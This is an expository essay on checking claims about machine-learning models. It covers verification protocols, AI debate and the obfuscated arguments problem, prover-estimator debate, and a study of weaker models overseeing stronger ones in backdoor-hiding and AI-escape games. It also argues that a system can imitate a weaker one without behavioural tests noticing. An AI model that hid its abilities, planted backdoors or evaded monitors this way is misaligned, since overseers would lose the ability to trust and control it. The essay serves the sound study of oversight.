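Measuring the error of h is easy. A thousand records are enough to estimate an error rate of 15 per cent to within about two points, however complicated the model is. Finding the lowest error in the class is harder. An error of 15 per cent is excellent if no model in the class gets below 14 per cent, but poor if one of them gets down to 2.

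The company can help by proving that every model in the class makes many mistakes. Suppose the class contains every rule of the form "predict a complication if the lab value is at or above a cut-off". Suppose also that 8 per cent of all patients had a value below 40 and a complication, while another 8 per cent had a value of at least 60 and no complication. A cut-off of 40 or more is wrong about everyone in the first group, and a cut-off below 40 is wrong about everyone in the second. Every cut-off is therefore wrong for at least 8 per cent of patients. If the company's own cut-off is wrong for 15 per cent, no other cut-off could have halved that error to 7.5 per cent.

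Goldwasser and colleagues extend this to rules with d separate cut-offs, each for its own range of values. The company now reports d pairs of groups and their shares of the population. Learning such a rule takes on the order of d records, but the client can check the company's list with only about √d records, ignoring logarithmic factors. The guarantee is weaker, since the model's error can be up to twice the lowest error in the class, plus ε. Learning a rule to this weaker standard without help still takes about d records, so the weaker standard doesn't explain why the client needs fewer.

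Checking a complete list of shares takes so little data because the client doesn't have to estimate each share. Suppose a company claims that records fall evenly into 10,000 cells, when they fall evenly into only 5,000 of them. A sample of 1,000 records leaves most cells empty, but the client can count pairs of records in the same cell. There would be about 50 such pairs if the claim were true, but the client will find about 100.

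A company's help doesn't always reduce the data needed. Goldwasser and colleagues also construct a class of models for which checking takes on the order of d records, the same as learning up to a logarithmic factor. In their proof, everyone in the population has the same outcome. Each model in the class is wrong about exactly half of roughly d² types of record, so the best model is the one whose mistakes fall on the rarest types. The client can't trust the company to say which types are rare, so it has to find out from its own records. This result applies when the client insists on a model from the class and doesn't allow a factor of two over the best model's error.

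In another protocol, the company can look up the outcome for any input it chooses, while the client sees only random records. The models are weighted sums of a few parities, which are thought to be hard to learn from random records, as in the earlier example with ten hidden features. The client asks the company to do the lookups and arranges the questions so that the client already knows the answers to a random subset. Suppose the client knows the answers to 100 questions, and the company cannot identify which ones. A company that falsifies 5 per cent of its answers then escapes detection with probability 0.95^100, or about 0.6 per cent.

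These protocols check how good a model is, not whether the company ran the training program as promised. Cryptographers have general methods for verifying that a computation was run correctly, but a correct computation on skewed data still produces a bad model. *Refereed Learning* (2025) makes the same distinction and describes those methods as unsuitable for checking how well a model performs.

*Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* (Bun, Desai and Ferreira Pinto, 2026) connects such protocols to the pseudorandomness model. It defines the fooling distance between two populations as the largest advantage that any test in a class has in telling them apart. In the paper's protocol, a company sends a client its model and a complete description of the population. The client then uses its own records to check the description against tests of the form "model f is wrong about this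 record", one for each f in a class of models. If no test has a large advantage, every model in the class has nearly the same error on the described population as on the real one. The client can therefore find the lowest error in the class by computing on the description, without collecting more data.

For models that output yes inside any of k intervals, this takes on the order of √k/ε² records, compared with k/ε² for learning. Bun and colleagues cite a 2023 result that rules out a much larger reduction. It shows that any protocol that works for all populations needs at least on the order of √d/ε² records for a class with VC dimension d, a standard measure of how many different patterns its models can fit. Their own protocol for unions of k rectangles reduces the number of records by only a factor of k^(1/7), before logarithmic factors, or about 7 for a million rectangles. They assume that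 an honest company knows the population exactly, and they don't try to limit how much it has to send.

### Debate before a weak judge

Each of these protocols depends on the mathematical structure of one class of models. In 2018, Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed a more general method, debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a human judge decides who wins. They proved that, if both debaters have unlimited computing power, a judge with little computing power can settle problems far too hard for the judge to solve alone.

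Suppose one debater claims to know the result of a million-step computation. It states the intermediate result at the halfway point, and its opponent says which half contains an error. The debaters then split that half in the same way. After 20 rounds, one step remains, and the judge can check it by hand.

The opponent can win only if it can tell which half contains the error. Barnes and Christiano report in *Debate update* that this condition failed when they tested debate with human debaters and judges. A dishonest debater could often construct an argument whose fatal error was very hard to locate. Barnes and Christiano call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

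For example, a dishonest debater might claim that the product of two large secret primes is itself prime. The debater divides the possible factors into ten intervals and claims, for each one, that it contains no factor. Both debaters can run a fast test that shows the number isn't prime, so both know that at least one of the ten claims is false. But to find out which one, they would have to locate a factor, and much of modern cryptography relies on that being infeasible. If the opponent picks an interval without a factor, the rest of the debate contains only true claims and the dishonest debater wins.

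Requiring debaters to write out every step in a form that people can check would prevent this, but *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that the resulting argument may be far too long even when the AI's own computation is short.

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025), one system, the prover, splits its claim into subclaims. Its opponent, the estimator, gives the probability that each subclaim is true instead of having to find the false one. The prover then picks a subclaim and says whether its probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues with that subclaim. A human judges the last one. Each time the prover is right about the direction of an error, it earns a reward proportional to the size of the error.

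Suppose one of ten subclaims is false and neither system can tell which. The estimator gives each a 10 per cent chance of being false. The prover will probably pick a true subclaim, for which the estimate is off by only 0.1. If the prover hides an error in the same way in the next round, the estimate is off by only 0.01, so the prover gains very little by hiding errors.

The proof uses outcome indistinguishability, with the prover as the tester. For any prover, there is an estimator whose probabilities the prover can't distinguish from the correct answers, on average over the questions. The construction repeatedly corrects the probabilities where the prover can find fault with them, much like the audit-and-correct procedure for predictors. Debate therefore still relies on the pseudorandomness model, and the weak judge needs an estimator with somewhat more computing power than the prover it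 opposes.

An honest prover is only sure to win if it knows the correct answer to every subclaim that could come up, people judge the final subclaims correctly, and its argument is stable. An argument is stable if, when each subclaim has at most a probability δ of being wrong, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρ × δ for some small number ρ. Suppose a claim rests on a majority of 60 studies, and 40 of them support it. Overturning a random quarter of those 40 removes the majority, so ρ is about 4. If the conclusion instead needs all 40 subclaims to be true, one error in a random subclaim overturns it, and ρ is 40.

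When no stable argument for a true claim exists, the estimator can defeat even an honest prover. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because the protocol can't distinguish true claims from false ones when the argument is unstable. The list of intervals without factors is unstable even for a prime number, so an honest prover would have to use another argument. The July 2026 revision of the paper corrects an error in the main theorem caused by an earlier definition of stability.

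The estimator may need a very large amount of computing. With q subclaims per step and d rounds, the theorem allows it on the order of q × 2^(3q) × n × d²/η² operations, where n is the length of the question and η is the extra reward a dishonest prover might still obtain. Each operation may include running the prover. An honest prover's guaranteed reward is only 1/ρ^(d+1), so η must be smaller than that.

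If each step is decided by a majority of five subclaims with the same correct answer, at least three must be wrong to change the result, so ρ is 5/3. Ten rounds can cover about 10 million final subclaims. To guarantee correct answers on 95 per cent of questions, the formula gives about 10^16 operations, even without the factor n and the unstated constant. Checking all 10 million subclaims would take much less computation. The theorem shows that the estimator's computation can grow more slowly than the full argument, but not that the method saves computation at practical sizes. A trained estimator might need far fewer operations than this worst-case bound.

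### Games between stronger and weaker models

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how well weaker language models oversee stronger ones. They tested 14 models, from a small version of Llama 3.2 to GPT-4o, in four games between a guard and an opponent that tries to defeat it. They measured each model's general ability by its Elo score from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on pairs of answers. They also gave it separate Elo scores as guard and as opponent in each game. A player rated 400 Elo points below another is expected to win one in eleven games between them.

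In Mafia, five villagers try to identify a secret killer among the players. In Debate, a judge who can't see the source text decides which of two models is right. In Backdoor Code, the guard looks for a fault the opponent has hidden in a program, and in Wargames, the guard tries to stop a fictional AI from escaping. The table gives the estimated success rate when the opponent's general score is 400 points above the guard's.

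| Game | How skill changes with general ability | Estimated success of oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Both sides improve, villagers faster | 13.5% |
| Debate | Judges improve, debaters don't | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Both sides improve, attackers faster | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Guards improve, the escaping AI doesn't | 9.4% |

The rate for Debate looks much better than the others partly because a judge who picks a side at random is right half the time, while a random player almost never wins the other games.

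Engels and colleagues estimated these rates for a 400-point gap by fitting lines to the scores and extending them. The largest gap in the experiment was 274 points, between the strongest model at 1,377 and the weakest at 1,103. For Backdoor Code, even the strongest attackers did no better than about 50 per cent against the weakest guards, so the low estimate of 10 per cent depends on the lines staying straight beyond the data.

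In Backdoor Code, stronger attackers improved because they more often produced a fault that worked, but their working faults were no harder to detect than those of weaker models. The trend therefore reflects programming skill more than skill at deception, and it may change once almost every attempt works. The opponents were also ordinary models instructed to play a role, and Wargames tests only whether another model, acting as narrator, writes a story in which the AI escapes.

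The estimates assume that developers use the best chain of overseers, in which a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes trusted and oversees the next. Every step has to succeed, so the probabilities multiply. In one of the paper's examples, the first overseer is 500 points below the last model to be overseen in general ability and 300 below it in the game. By the paper's formula, direct oversight succeeds 15 per cent of the time. Adding one model halfway between them raises this to 18 per cent, while adding two gives 16 per cent. The formula treats the steps as independent, so it ignores the possibility that a bad model that passes one step helps the next one pass.

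### Letting anyone add a test

An auditor can also expand the test class by inviting others to look for failures. In 2022, Globus-Harris, Kearns and Roth proposed a scheme for doing this, called bias bounties. Anyone may submit a group of people and a model that makes fewer errors on that group than the current one. The auditor compares the two models on fresh records. If the improvement is large enough, the new model replaces the current one for that group only.

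Each repair reduces the overall error by the group's share of the population times the improvement within the group. Suppose the auditor accepts only submissions that reduce the overall error by at least half a percentage point. A model that starts with an error of 20 per cent can then be repaired at most 40 times, however many people take part and however much computing power they have.

Groups can overlap, so a repair for people over 60 might undo an earlier repair for women. If that happens, the scheme goes back to the earlier version for women. This correction lowers the overall error again, so it counts towards the same limit.

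Finding a failure can take far more computation than confirming it. In the earlier example with ten features, a participant who discovered the parity rule could submit it for the whole population, and the auditor could confirm it from a few records. One repair would reduce the error from 50 per cent to 0.

Even with the limit on repairs, the final model may be bad for some people. When submissions stop, the auditor knows only that nobody who tried has found a large enough improvement. As in the earlier audits, small groups get little protection: in a group with 1 per cent of the population, only an improvement of at least 50 points would count. The scheme also doesn't equalize error rates between groups, since some outcomes may be harder to predict for one group than for another. Because participants learn from each decision, the auditor must limit what repeated scoring reveals about the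 test records.

### The claim, the records and the coin tosses

All these methods need a claim precise enough to check, and even then they can't establish some important claims. In the game with two networks, correct answers show that the prover can tell the networks apart, but wrong answers don't show that it can't, because a prover that knows the answer can still answer at random. Mahran proves more generally that a system can answer just as a weaker system would if it draws every distinction its evaluator draws and knows how the evaluator perceives its replies. No test of behaviour can detect an exact imitation, so questioning alone can't establish that a system lacks a dangerous ability. Adding another monitor improves the evaluation only if the new monitor can distinguish some inputs that the existing ones confuse.

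The auditor also needs records that the company can't select. Suppose a model is wrong for 15 per cent of patients, and the company removes half of those patients from the records it hands over. The measured error falls to about 8 per cent, and no later question about the remaining records will reveal the omission. Freivalds' check has the same limit, because it confirms that C is the product of A and B even if the company filled A with invented measurements.

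Finally, the company must be unable to foresee the questions or recognize which of them are checks. Volkswagen's software could cheat because it recognized the published test schedule. Similarly, if an auditor drew its questions from the random number generator Dual_EC_DRBG and revealed the random numbers after each round, a company that held the generator's hidden key could work out the questions for every later round before making its next claim. It could then submit a false matrix product that passes all of Freivalds' checks.
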